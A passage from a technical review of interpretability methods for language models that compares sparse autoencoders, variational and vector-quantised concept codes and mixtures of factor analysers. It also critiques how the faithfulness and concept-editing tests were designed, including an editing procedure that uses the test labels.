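| Cross-layer SAE concept removed | 0.436 | 0.466 | 0.909 | 0.873 |
| CLVQ-VAE code removed | 0.059 | 0.531 | 0.785 | 0.611 |

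Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE had the lowest accuracy in five, LACOAT's clusters in three, the single-layer codebook in two and each kind of SAE in one. The paper's main result is a 93% drop in accuracy, from 0.878 to 0.059. Spanning two layers contributed little to that drop, because accuracy with the single-layer codebook was 0.063. CLVQ-VAE had lower accuracy than that codebook in nine of the 12 combinations, but by more than 0.05 in only three.

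The removal must have reversed the label signal rather than erased it, because accuracy fell to 0.059. A probe with no information about two balanced classes would be right about half the time, but this one was wrong about 94% of the time. Suppose the second number in a vector encodes sentiment, a positive review has the representation $(10, 1)$, and its most important word has the code $(10, 2)$. Removing the code's direction leaves $(0.19, -0.96)$, so the review now looks negative. Likewise, a negative review at $(10, -1)$ with the code $(10, -2)$ now looks positive. The probe gets both wrong, although the label is still fully recoverable. Something similar may have happened in RoBERTa, whose codes share a large common component. Their average cosine similarity was 0.75 on film reviews, where 1 means the same direction.

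Garg and colleagues also removed codes belonging to other tokens. On film reviews with RoBERTa, this lowered accuracy to 0.62, a smaller drop than removing the selected code caused, so the selected code has a specific effect. Removing the selected code lowered accuracy more in eight of the nine combinations they tested. But their sampling favoured codes far from the selected one, which made this result more likely.

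Garg, Yu and Sajjad's plain-language summary of the work, *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, describes the drop as a fall in the model's accuracy, but the experiment measured the probe's accuracy. The modified vector never passed through the model's remaining layers or output stage, so the result shows that the code contains a direction related to the label but doesn't show that the model uses it. LACOAT's ablation test, by contrast, runs the classifier's head on the edited embedding.

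### Do the codes make sense to readers?

The codes distinguish between uses of a word. In a harsh film review, "entertainment" had a code with 91% of its words from negative reviews. In an enthusiastic review, it had a code with 97% of its words from positive reviews. Another review praised actors' impersonations, but the model labelled it negative. The code for the review's most important word also contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped". Garg and colleagues conclude that the model associates imitation with negative sentiment. As with VALC's "air" example, this is a reasonable hypothesis, and rewording the review could test it.

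They also had four language models rate how well each method's concepts supported the prediction, on a scale from 1 to 3. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and LACOAT's clusters 1.68. CLVQ-VAE's reported win rate of 66.7% comes from comparing two methods at a time. It must have come first among all four in fewer than half of the settings, because the average of one divided by its rank was 0.611. The models rated a version of CLVQ-VAE whose codebook started from a clustering by angle, not by distance as in the removal test.

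In a further test, 14 people guessed the model's label for 19 film-review sentences from word clouds alone. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with LACOAT's clusters. The difference is clear, but it comes from few sentences and one dataset. It shows that the codes' words suggest the predicted label, but not that the codes caused the prediction.

### In what sense a discrete code is variational

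The "variational" in CLVQ-VAE's name comes from the variational autoencoder, which maximises the ELBO. For a code $z$ and data $x$, the ELBO is the average of $\log p(x\mid z)$, called the likelihood term, minus a KL term.

Suppose the encoder always picks one code, and the prior $p(z)$ makes all $K$ codes equally likely. The KL term is then $\log K$ for every input (5.99 for 400 codes), so it doesn't affect training. If $p(x\mid z)$ is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the likelihood term is the negative squared error, up to a constant scale and offset. Minimising the reconstruction error is therefore the same as maximising an ELBO whose approximate posterior puts all its probability on one code. In the "trump" example, the ELBO for this all-or-nothing family fell short of the log evidence.

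CLVQ-VAE does not fit even this limited case. The commitment loss is not part of the ELBO. When the quantiser samples from five codes, the KL term equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of the choice. This term varies between inputs, but the loss omits it. CLVQ-VAE also predicts a higher layer from a lower one, so any bound would be on the likelihood of the higher-layer embeddings given the lower-layer ones. Its final output is one code per word, with no posterior probability, so a user gets the same kind of answer as from LACOAT's clusters.

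## Sparse autoencoders and mixtures as probabilistic concept models

LACOAT and CLVQ-VAE give each word a single concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several. It rewrites an activation (any vector inside the model, such as a contextual embedding) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is a candidate concept. The embedding of "Trump" in "Trump bought the tower" might be the sum of a direction for surnames, one for property and one for politics. Researchers mostly use SAEs on generative models.

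### The penalty as a prior

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a code $z$ from the activation $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = g(W_e^{\top}x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

In the simplest version, $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This function is called ReLU. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $z_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the activation. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has numbers. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, provided that only a few are active at a time. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the amounts, known as an L1 penalty:

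$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, use a Bayesian reading of this loss that dates from work on vision in the 1990s. Suppose each activation arises by drawing a code from a prior, multiplying it by $D$, and adding Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. Let the prior be a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|z_j|/b}$ and therefore has a sharp peak at zero. Leaving out the bias, the posterior satisfies

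$$-\log p(z\mid x) = \frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{b}\sum_j|z_j| + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $2s^2$ gives the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2s^2/b$, so the code that minimises the loss is the most probable one under the posterior. If amounts cannot be negative, the prior is the right half of the Laplace distribution.

The penalty shrinks large amounts and sets small ones to zero. With a single direction and $\lambda = 1$, for example, the best amount is 2.5 for an activation of 3 and exactly zero for an activation of 0.4.

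But a zero in the code doesn't mean that the concept is probably absent. With $s^2 = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the posterior for the activation of 0.4 peaks at zero but has a mean of 0.53. Because the Laplace prior is continuous, both it and the posterior give zero probability to an amount of exactly zero. The zeros appear because the code reports only the posterior's peak, not the whole distribution. For the same reason, the loss is not an ELBO. It omits the entropy term, which is larger when $q$ is more spread out, so an SAE's code has no measure of uncertainty.

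Two popular variants change how the zeros arise. A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each concept and zeroes amounts below it, without shrinking those above. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each choice implies an assumption about the data. ReLU and JumpReLU can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. Top-K can separate concepts by angle, but it gives every input the same number of active concepts. Changing the encoder can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others, even if the reconstruction error hardly changes.

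### Fast and exact inference

Sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs, searches for the best code separately for each activation. An SAE replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step. Using one learned rule for every input is called amortised inference, and the accuracy lost by doing so is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that an SAE's gap is zero only if its encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation. VALC repeats its updates for every document, so it has no amortisation gap, although its simple family of distributions still limits its accuracy.

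In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that the usual sparse autoencoder's encoder isn't flexible enough to recover the sparse code from activations that combine at most $K$ of $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions. The result holds when $K$ is at least 2 and $M$ is smaller than $N$ but large enough for an exact method to recover the code.

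An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows the difficulty. Suppose the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have length one and point 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. The encoder's formula for concept 1 is linear wherever its output is positive. It should give 1 for the activation $d_1$ and 2 for $2d_1$, so it must give 0.5 for $d_1/2$. It should also give 1 for both $d_1+d_2$ and $d_1+d_3$. But $d_1/2$ is the average of those two activations, so a linear formula would have to give 1 there too. No choice of weights satisfies all four requirements. A search for the non-negative code with the smallest total satisfies them all, because it can treat each activation separately.

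O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on eight-dimensional synthetic data with 16 concepts, three of them active at a time. More elaborate inference methods recovered the true codes substantially better with little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with additional layers also produced more interpretable features.

The theorem covers every sparse combination of concepts, but real text may contain far fewer. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the gap can be small on data like the training data. They use a condition that anyone can check on a trained SAE. For a fixed set of active concepts, the least-squares code leaves a residual perpendicular to all of their directions. If part of the residual lies along an active direction, changing the amount of that concept would reduce the error. An L1 penalty breaks this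 condition by design, since the code of 2.5 for an activation of 3 leaves 0.5 unexplained. The gap means that a concept may be missing from an explanation because the encoder failed to find it.

### A Gaussian for every amount

A variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE) replaces each amount with a distribution. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the standard construction, which adds the machinery of a variational autoencoder to a Top-K SAE. The encoder now produces two numbers for every concept, a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$. The model then takes three steps:

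1. It samples an amount $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$ for each concept, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise.
2. It keeps the $k$ samples with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero.
3. It adds up the selected directions to rebuild the activation.

The loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))$$

plus a small term that revives unused concepts. Without that term, and with $\beta = 1$, this is minus an ELBO, up to a constant, for a model whose decoder applies Top-K and adds Gaussian noise. Lowering $\beta$ is equivalent to assuming less noise in the activations. The Gaussian prior does not favour exact zeros, so all the sparsity comes from Top-K.

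Baker and Li hypothesised that the sampling noise would make concepts more general. Noise limits how much information the amount of one concept can carry. If the variance of a concept's mean across words is 1, the limit is 0.35 nats with a noise variance of 1 and 2.3 nats with a noise variance of 0.01. When the limit is low, the model should lose the finest distinctions first, such as the difference between two nearly identical concepts.

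The training data were activations of 512 numbers each from GELU-1L, a language model with a single layer. The dictionary had 2,048 concepts, and Top-K kept 256 of them per word, a list that would be far too long to read as an explanation. Each main configuration had 13 training runs with different random seeds. The results here are from the revised version of the paper.

### Without sampling, the KL term is an ordinary penalty

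Public implementations fix every variance at 1 and skip the sampling, so the decoder receives the means. The KL term then reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\mu_j^2$, and the model becomes a Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty on the means. It is no longer trained on an ELBO, because the KL term assumes noise that the decoder never receives.

Even so, the released vSAE at first gave clearly different results from a Top-K SAE with this penalty. Baker and Li traced the difference to five implementation details:

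- whether the KL term starts at full strength or increases gradually;
- the form of the bias;
- the initial length of the decoder's directions;
- the distribution of the decoder's initial weights;
- a correction to the decoder's gradient.

With the first three details matched, the vSAE explained 82.8% of the variance in the activations, against 84.6% for the penalised SAE. With all five matched, the difference was 0.03 percentage points and was not statistically significant. None of these details appears in the loss function, so someone comparing two SAE methods by their published losses could mistake an effect of the code for an effect of the method.

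The penalty does not favour general concepts either. If anything, it favours duplicates. For example, splitting an amount of 2 equally between two concepts with the same direction reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2.

### With sampling, Top-K selects noise

Baker and Li turned sampling on and let the model learn its variances. With a KL weight of only $\beta = 0.0001$, the model explained 0.329 of the variance, compared with 0.900 for an ordinary Top-K SAE. With a weight of 0.01 or more, it explained none. Removing the KL term raised the share only to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the drop. The other 96.1% must come from the sampling, since the same code with sampling off scored 0.889 even at $\beta = 1$.

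The noise changes which concepts Top-K selects. In one trained checkpoint, Baker and Li passed the same word through the encoder twice and compared the two sets of 256 concepts. The Jaccard index, the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.109, compared with 0.067 for two random selections. This corresponds to about 50 shared concepts, compared with 32 by chance.

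Part of the explanation is that amounts near the cutoff are almost equal. In an SAE trained without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest values was 0.0001. The smallest noise the vSAE's code allows has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 500 times as large. But swapping two concepts with nearly equal amounts should do little harm. The more serious problem is that the noise is large compared with many of the means. Of the concepts selected in one pass, 71% were outside the top 256 by mean, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero.

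Top-K makes this worse because it selects the largest values. Suppose 1,000 concepts have a mean of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 45 of them will have a sampled magnitude above 0.4, and each will outrank a concept that is present with a sampled amount of 0.3. The decoder then adds these 45 irrelevant directions in substantial amounts. Switching off the noise after training and reading the means would give the same concepts every time, but the dictionary would still have been trained on the noisy selections.

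Baker and Li also varied the initial noise and tried JumpReLU with a target of 256 active concepts. The table gives some of their results.

| Initial noise | Top-K: variance explained | Top-K: Jaccard | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: Jaccard | JumpReLU: active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
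| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |

JumpReLU does not fix the number of active concepts, and its selections are much more stable under moderate noise. However, the number of active concepts can become hard to control. At the highest noise level, concept amounts fell below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds, leaving 122 active concepts.

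For Top-K, reconstruction and stability both improve as noise falls, and Baker and Li take this as evidence that the scrambled selection causes the poor reconstruction. But noise affects both, so the correlation alone can't show that one causes the other. Their JumpReLU results suggest that scrambling is only part of the cause. Across seven settings with 240 to 320 active concepts, the Jaccard index stayed between 0.708 and 0.724 while the variance explained ranged from 0.679 to 0.785. Noise also distorts the amounts of correctly selected concepts, which would reduce the variance explained even if the selection never changed.

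Baker and Li suggest three remedies but do not test them. The first is to put the noise into the selection decision and train through a smoothed version of that decision, as existing techniques do for other discrete choices. The second is to use separate mechanisms to decide whether a concept is present and how much of it there is. The third is a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each concept some probability of being exactly zero. This prior seems the most useful for explanation, because the posterior would then include the probability that a concept is absent, which an ordinary SAE cannot provide.

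The study covers one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one value of $k$. A smaller $k$ would probably leave wider gaps at the cutoff, since the largest values in a sample tend to be further apart. Two interpretability benchmarks ranked a single pair of checkpoints in opposite orders, so it is unclear whether the vSAE's concepts are any better.

### VAEase

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with a different construction called VAEase, which makes the code sparse through the KL term rather than a Top-K step. A concept with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to the KL term, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore leaves a concept as pure noise unless it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh this penalty.

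An ordinary variational autoencoder has the same incentive, but it tends to use the same concepts for every input. If a concept is inactive for some inputs, the decoder receives pure noise from it. The simplest defence is to set the concept's direction to zero, which removes it for all inputs. VAEase instead multiplies each sampled amount by a gate:

$$\tilde{z}_j = (1-\sigma_j)\,z_j$$

The gate blocks the noise when $\sigma_j$ is near 1 and passes the amount through almost unchanged when $\sigma_j$ is near 0. This lets the decoder keep a direction that only some inputs need.

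Lu and colleagues tested this on three groups of synthetic points, each drawn from its own four-dimensional subspace. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 active dimensions for the three groups. The ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 for each, close to the three subspaces' combined total of 12, and an L1 SAE used between 8 and 11. Lu and colleagues also proved that the best possible VAEase solution uses the right number of dimensions for each group as the assumed noise goes to zero. The theorem requires at least as many latent dimensions as all the groups have in total, which would be very large if every topic in a corpus formed its own group.

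They then compared the methods on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| L1 SAE | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active dimensions. However, the code had only 300 dimensions for activations with 512, whereas SAEs normally use a code larger than the activations. Lu and colleagues say that explaining language models was outside the scope of their work. They counted active dimensions but did not check whether any of them corresponded to a readable concept.

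The gate also weakens the probabilistic interpretation, because it depends on $\sigma_j$, which the encoder computes from the activation $x$. The decoder therefore needs information about $x$ to generate $x$, so the loss is not an ELBO for an ordinary latent-variable model of activations.

VAEase avoids the main fault Baker and Li found, because noise in an inactive concept cannot displace an active one. Their results are evidence against sampling before a hard selection, but not against Gaussian codes in general. Baker and Li did not test VAEase, and the two papers used different models and dictionary sizes, so their figures cannot be compared directly. LangVAE, a 2025 framework, builds variational autoencoders on top of pretrained language models to produce compact codes for text, rather than to break down the activations of an existing model.

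### Mixtures of factor analysers

VALC's Gaussian concepts and an SAE's directions are more alike than they seem. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) places such models on a scale from sparse to dense. Mixture models are at the sparse end, with exactly one hidden unit active for each observation, and factor analysis is at the dense end, with nearly all units active. Sparse coding lies between them.

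Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine the two ends of the scale. In their mixture of factor analysers, each concept is a region of activation space with a centre and a few directions in which its members vary:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

The model samples a region $k$, draws a low-dimensional vector $z$ from a standard Gaussian, multiplies it by the matrix $W_k$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ that is independent in each dimension. Each region is a Gaussian with covariance $W_kW_k^{\top} + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the covariance of the noise. This form of covariance makes VALC's idea practical for larger models. A full covariance matrix for the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B has about 8.4 million distinct entries per concept, while $W_k$ has 40,960 if each region has ten directions.

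The mixture needs no variational approximation because it treats the centres and directions as parameters to fit and has no document proportions linking one word's concept to another's. Training can therefore maximise the likelihood directly. Once the model is fitted, the exact posterior over regions can be computed quickly for each activation with Bayes' rule, as in the "trump" example with known clusters.

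Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. Each had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as one for genres of fiction. Gemma's regions tended to follow individual words, while Llama's mostly followed themes. Several regions often shared a theme. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so a single region may be only part of what a person would call a concept.

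They also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. The score was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public SAEs. The comparison is uneven because a mixture's decomposition has two parts, a centre and an offset, while an SAE's has many. Annotators also judged an offset by whether the activation's neighbours shared a theme, whereas an SAE concept had to match an existing written description. Much of a centre's length may also come from the average that all activations share, which would give the centre a large weight without providing much information about the particular word.

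Interventions give better evidence. In a benchmark that tests whether a method can find and change a specific variable, such as the continent a city belongs to, the mixtures beat SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task. On Gemma, they scored 85.7 for continents, against 71.7 for SAEs and 84.2 for the leading supervised method. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centres, the scores for continents, countries and languages hardly changed, but the score on a multiple-choice task, where the variable is the position of the answer, fell from 80 to 39. The offsets therefore contain information that the model uses. VALC's output would leave this information out, because it reports only how likely each concept is. However, Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training data and used labelled examples to select the relevant components, so the result shows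 that the regions are useful for finding a known variable but doesn't show that they reveal an unknown one.

In most settings, moving an activation towards a centre also steered the generated text better than adding an SAE direction. This edit replaces part of the original activation. Its effect shows that the model responds to the region, but the original output may have had other causes.

Rotating the directions within a region leaves its covariance unchanged, so the data determine the subspace of the offsets but not the individual directions. Shafran and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the subspace as a whole. Their labels for single directions, such as the one for sports leagues, may depend on the rotation that training happened to produce.

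### Priors over a whole text

The mixture treats every activation as independent of the ones before it. Lubana and colleagues find the same assumption in SAEs. The SAE loss is a sum over tokens, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of priors:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t)$$

Under this prior, the concepts at one token are independent of those at the next, and the expected number of active concepts is the same at every token. VALC is less restrictive because its document proportions link the words of a text, but it ignores word order.

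Measurements on two language models contradict both parts of the SAE assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at each position increased steadily through the text, and up to 80% of the variance in an activation could be reconstructed from the activations of the preceding 500 tokens. Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE that allows too few active concepts for the local dimension of the data must use different sets of concepts for some activations that are very close together. The explanation would then show a sudden switch where the model changed smoothly.

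Codes at different tokens can be dependent even when the prior treats them as independent. Each activation already contains information from earlier words, and an L1 SAE can infer the same concept at ten successive tokens if the activations support it. The prior doesn't make a concept more probable because it was active at earlier tokens. Top-K, in contrast, fixes the number of concepts, so that number cannot grow with the context.

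Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism predicts one part from the preceding activations, and an ordinary sparse encoder handles the rest, which is the new information at each token. The independence assumption then applies only to this new part. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed them about as accurately as standard SAEs. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part.

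The predictable part followed the structure of the text more closely than SAE codes did. In stories, its codes were similar within an event and changed between events, while SAE codes tended to group repeated words such as "and". In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading and SAE codes by the misleading one.

Some of this smoothness comes from the design, because the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens and neighbouring tokens have almost the same history. A simple running average would also change slowly, though it would not necessarily find the correct reading of an ambiguous sentence. The predictable part has no sparsity penalty, so it does not provide a short list of concepts. When a prediction depends on the general direction of a text, such as the sentiment of a long review, the relevant information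 may well be in this part, which is the harder of the two to interpret.

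## Testing faithfulness by reading out and editing concepts

Two kinds of experiment are meant to show that concepts explain a model's output. A read-out test trains a simple predictor to recover the output from the concepts alone. An editing test removes a concept from the model's internal vectors and measures how the output changes. Wang and colleagues ran both on VALC, and Yu and colleagues ran an editing test on LACOAT. The reported scores are high, but poor explanations could also have scored well.

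### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Suppose an explanation names a part $E$ of the input $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Two measures compare this probability before and after a change to the input:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(E), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus E)$$

Here $p(E)$ is the probability when the model receives only the named part, and $p(x \setminus E)$ is the probability when it receives everything else. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is positive, and the explanation is "praise for actors". If the model is 85% sure when it receives only the praise, sufficiency is 0.05. A low value is good because it means the named part is nearly enough for the prediction. If the model is 55% sure when it receives the rest of the review, comprehensiveness is 0.35, and a high value is good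 for this measure.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a review praises both the actors and the plot, for example, either kind of praise may be enough for a positive label. Removing the praise for the actors then changes the prediction little, even though the model uses it.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) breaks an image classifier's activations into concepts anchored to language. When the experimenters replaced the language-based amounts of each concept with amounts learned from the data, accuracy did not change, but the score for deleting concepts fell from 0.902 to 0.507. On retinal photographs, four methods had the same score for inserting concepts and nearly the same accuracy, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 to 0.954.

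Removing a concept from a vector is less straightforward than removing a word from a text because there are several ways to do it. One can subtract the concept's vector, project out its direction or replace its amount with an average, and these edits can have different effects.

### VALC's read-out scores

Wang and colleagues fed each method's explanations to a logistic regression and called the regression's accuracy "faithfulness". For VALC, the natural input is $\theta$, the document's concept proportions.

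| Dataset | VALC | CETopic | BERTopic | SHAP or LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 89.8% | 79.2% | 17.2% | 5.8% |
| M10 | 99.5% | 96.4% | 87.6% | 13.9% |
| BBC News | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.6% | 22.9% |
| Average | 96.4% | 91.9% | 56.5% | 14.2% |

The VALC paper does not state whether the regression predicts the classifier's output or the true label, or whether the scores come from training or test documents. The target is more likely the classifier's output. On M10, a fully fine-tuned BERT gets 82.54% of the true labels right, so a regression on 100 concept proportions would be very unlikely to get 99.5% right on unseen texts. VALC's scores also exceed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the other two datasets. PACE, from the same group, uses the model's predictions on test data for its faithfulness score.

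Another experiment also suggests that the 89.8% accuracy was not measured against the true labels of test documents. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the CLS embedding and $\theta$ together. Adding $\theta$ raised accuracy on the true labels from 51.26% to 51.74% on 20 Newsgroups, from 69.74% to 70.76% on M10 and from 93.72% to 94.90% on BBC News. The gain on 20 Newsgroups is about eight documents out of 1,631. If $\theta$ alone predicted those labels with 89.8% accuracy, adding it should have helped far more. The regression could still have predicted true labels if Wang and colleagues scored it on training documents and had fine-tuned the backbone on the same documents, since fine-tuning can separate training texts by label almost perfectly.

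The BBC News scores appear to come from held-out documents. The test set contained a tenth of the 2,225 articles, about 223, and the validation set contained another tenth. The baseline scores of 22.9% and 64.6% correspond to 51 and 144 correct answers out of 223. Two arbitrary percentages would both match whole numbers of documents out of 223 only about 5% of the time.

The baselines are hard to compare. SHAP and LIME score close to chance, which would be 5%, 10% and 20% if the classes were equally common. But if the head is linear and SHAP treats the 768 coordinates of the CLS embedding as independent, its values for one class are those coordinates, shifted and rescaled, and a regression on them should recover the label easily. The low scores are probably due to how the experimenters turned the attributions into inputs, which the paper does not describe.

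BERTopic and CETopic put each document in a single group, so a regression on the group can learn only each group's most common label. VALC supplies 100 fractional proportions, and its lead over CETopic may come from this richer format. The CLS embedding itself would rank as the best explanation by this measure, despite being uninterpreted. It would score close to 100%, because the classifier computes its label from that vector and a regression could learn the same function.

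### Why a successful read-out does not show use

VALC infers $\theta$ without using the predicted label, so its score isn't circular like PACE's. But the classifier never receives $\theta$, and $\theta$ and the label can agree simply because both depend on the same text.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews using only words of praise and blame, and its data contains horror reviews that are 90% negative, while 90% of all other reviews are positive. A "horror" concept would predict the classifier's label about 90% of the time, even though deleting every reference to horror would not change any labels. Probing studies had the same problem when probes recovered properties that a model's task did not require.

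Two controls would make a read-out more informative. The first is to predict BERT's labels from word counts or from concepts inferred from a different model's embeddings. If these predictions scored as high as VALC's, the read-out would show that the texts are easy to classify, but nothing specific to BERT. The second is to test the regression on texts that break the usual correlation, such as favourable reviews of horror films. A concept that is only correlated with the real cause should predict BERT's labels poorly on these texts.

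### How VALC edits an embedding

An editing test comes closer to measuring use, because the classifier processes the changed vector. VALC starts by finding the mixture of concept centres nearest to the CLS embedding $c$:

$$\min_x \Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k\mu_k - c \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to } x_k \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k = 1$$

This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The solution gives every concept a weight $x_k$. As printed, the editing algorithm then does the following for each document:

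1. For every concept $k$, it subtracts $\omega x_k\mu_k$ from $c$, where $\omega$ is a constant that sets the strength of the edit.
2. It runs the classifier on each edited vector and computes the loss against the document's label $y$.
3. It keeps the edit with the lowest loss.

The label in the second step comes from the dataset, not from the classifier. For example, suppose the centre of a "matches" concept is (4, 0), the centre of an "elections" concept is (0, 2), and a document's CLS embedding is (3, 1). The classifier predicts "sport" if the embedding's first number is larger and "politics" if the second is. The mixture of the two centres nearest to this embedding has weights 0.7 and 0.3, and $\omega$ is 1.

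| Edit | Resulting vector | Classifier's answer | Margin in favour of sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | Sport | 2 |
| Subtract "matches" | (0.2, 1) | Politics | −0.8 |
| Subtract "elections" | (3, 0.4) | Sport | 2.6 |

The algorithm subtracts "matches" if the true label is politics, which corrects the error, and "elections" if the true label is sport, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The edited classifier is therefore correct whichever label is true, even though the text, the embedding and the unedited classifier are the same in both cases.

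The algorithm can also leave a document unchanged by subtracting a concept whose weight is exactly zero. Quadratic programmes of this kind often give some concepts zero weight, and when such a concept is available, the loss on that document cannot rise.

### What produced the accuracy gains?

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on test documents after editing. The backbone and classifier stayed fixed throughout, except in the last row.

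| Edit | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.26% | 69.74% | 93.72% |
| VALC, random concept | 51.13% | 69.76% | 93.72% |
| VALC, $\omega = 1$ | 54.63% | 73.56% | 95.52% |
| VALC, best $\omega$ | 62.54% | 80.74% | 96.41% |
| BERTopic | 60.76% | 76.79% | 95.52% |
| SHAP or LIME | 61.74% | 75.60% | 95.96% |
| CETopic | 61.93% | 79.18% | 96.86% |
| None, but backbone and classifier fine-tuned | 64.38% | 82.54% | 97.76% |

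Wang and colleagues describe VALC's results as nearly equal to those of fine-tuning, which they call the oracle. But a fine-tuned model classifies test documents without their labels. If the experiment followed the printed algorithm, the editing used the label of every test document, so nobody could obtain this accuracy on new, unlabeled texts.

The differences between methods are also small. VALC beats CETopic by ten documents out of 1,631 on 20 Newsgroups and by 13 out of 836 on M10. On BBC News it loses by one article out of 223. The results on that dataset, from no editing to full fine-tuning, span nine articles.

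The row for SHAP and LIME is an unintended control. The edit subtracts the batch average from only one of the CLS embedding's 768 coordinates. SHAP and LIME have the same accuracy because, as the paper explains, the procedure is identical for both. The two methods normally produce different scores, so those scores probably didn't determine which coordinate was edited. A coordinate of a BERT embedding has no obvious meaning, yet editing one raised accuracy on 20 Newsgroups by 10.48 points, compared with 11.28 for VALC, probably because the experimenters again used the true label to choose the best edit. VALC's advantage was larger on M10, where it gained 11.00 points compared with 5.86, so its concepts may contribute something there.

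The random-concept row does not test this possibility, because its edit differs from VALC's main edit in two ways. It uses a randomly chosen concept instead of the one that best fits the label, and it subtracts only $1/K$ of that concept's centre, or 1% with 100 concepts. An edit this small would probably have little effect whichever concept was used.

Raising the edit strength $\omega$ from 1 to its best value accounts for 7.91 of the 11.28 points gained on 20 Newsgroups. The paper does not state which documents the experimenters used to tune $\omega$. If they used the test set, that would have raised the reported accuracy further.

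A hypothetical calculation shows how much selection alone could achieve. Suppose a random edit corrects a given error only 0.5% of the time. If 100 such edits succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

Someone who tries all 100 edits and keeps the best would correct about 39% of errors, even though each edit rarely works on its own. On 20 Newsgroups, VALC corrected 184 more documents than it spoiled, a net gain equal to about 23% of the original errors. If the edits were independent, a success rate of 0.26% each would be enough to produce that gain. Real edits of one embedding are not independent, because the closer a document is to the boundary between two labels, the more likely any edit is to correct it. The calculation therefore shows that selecting the best edit could explain the gain, but not that it did.

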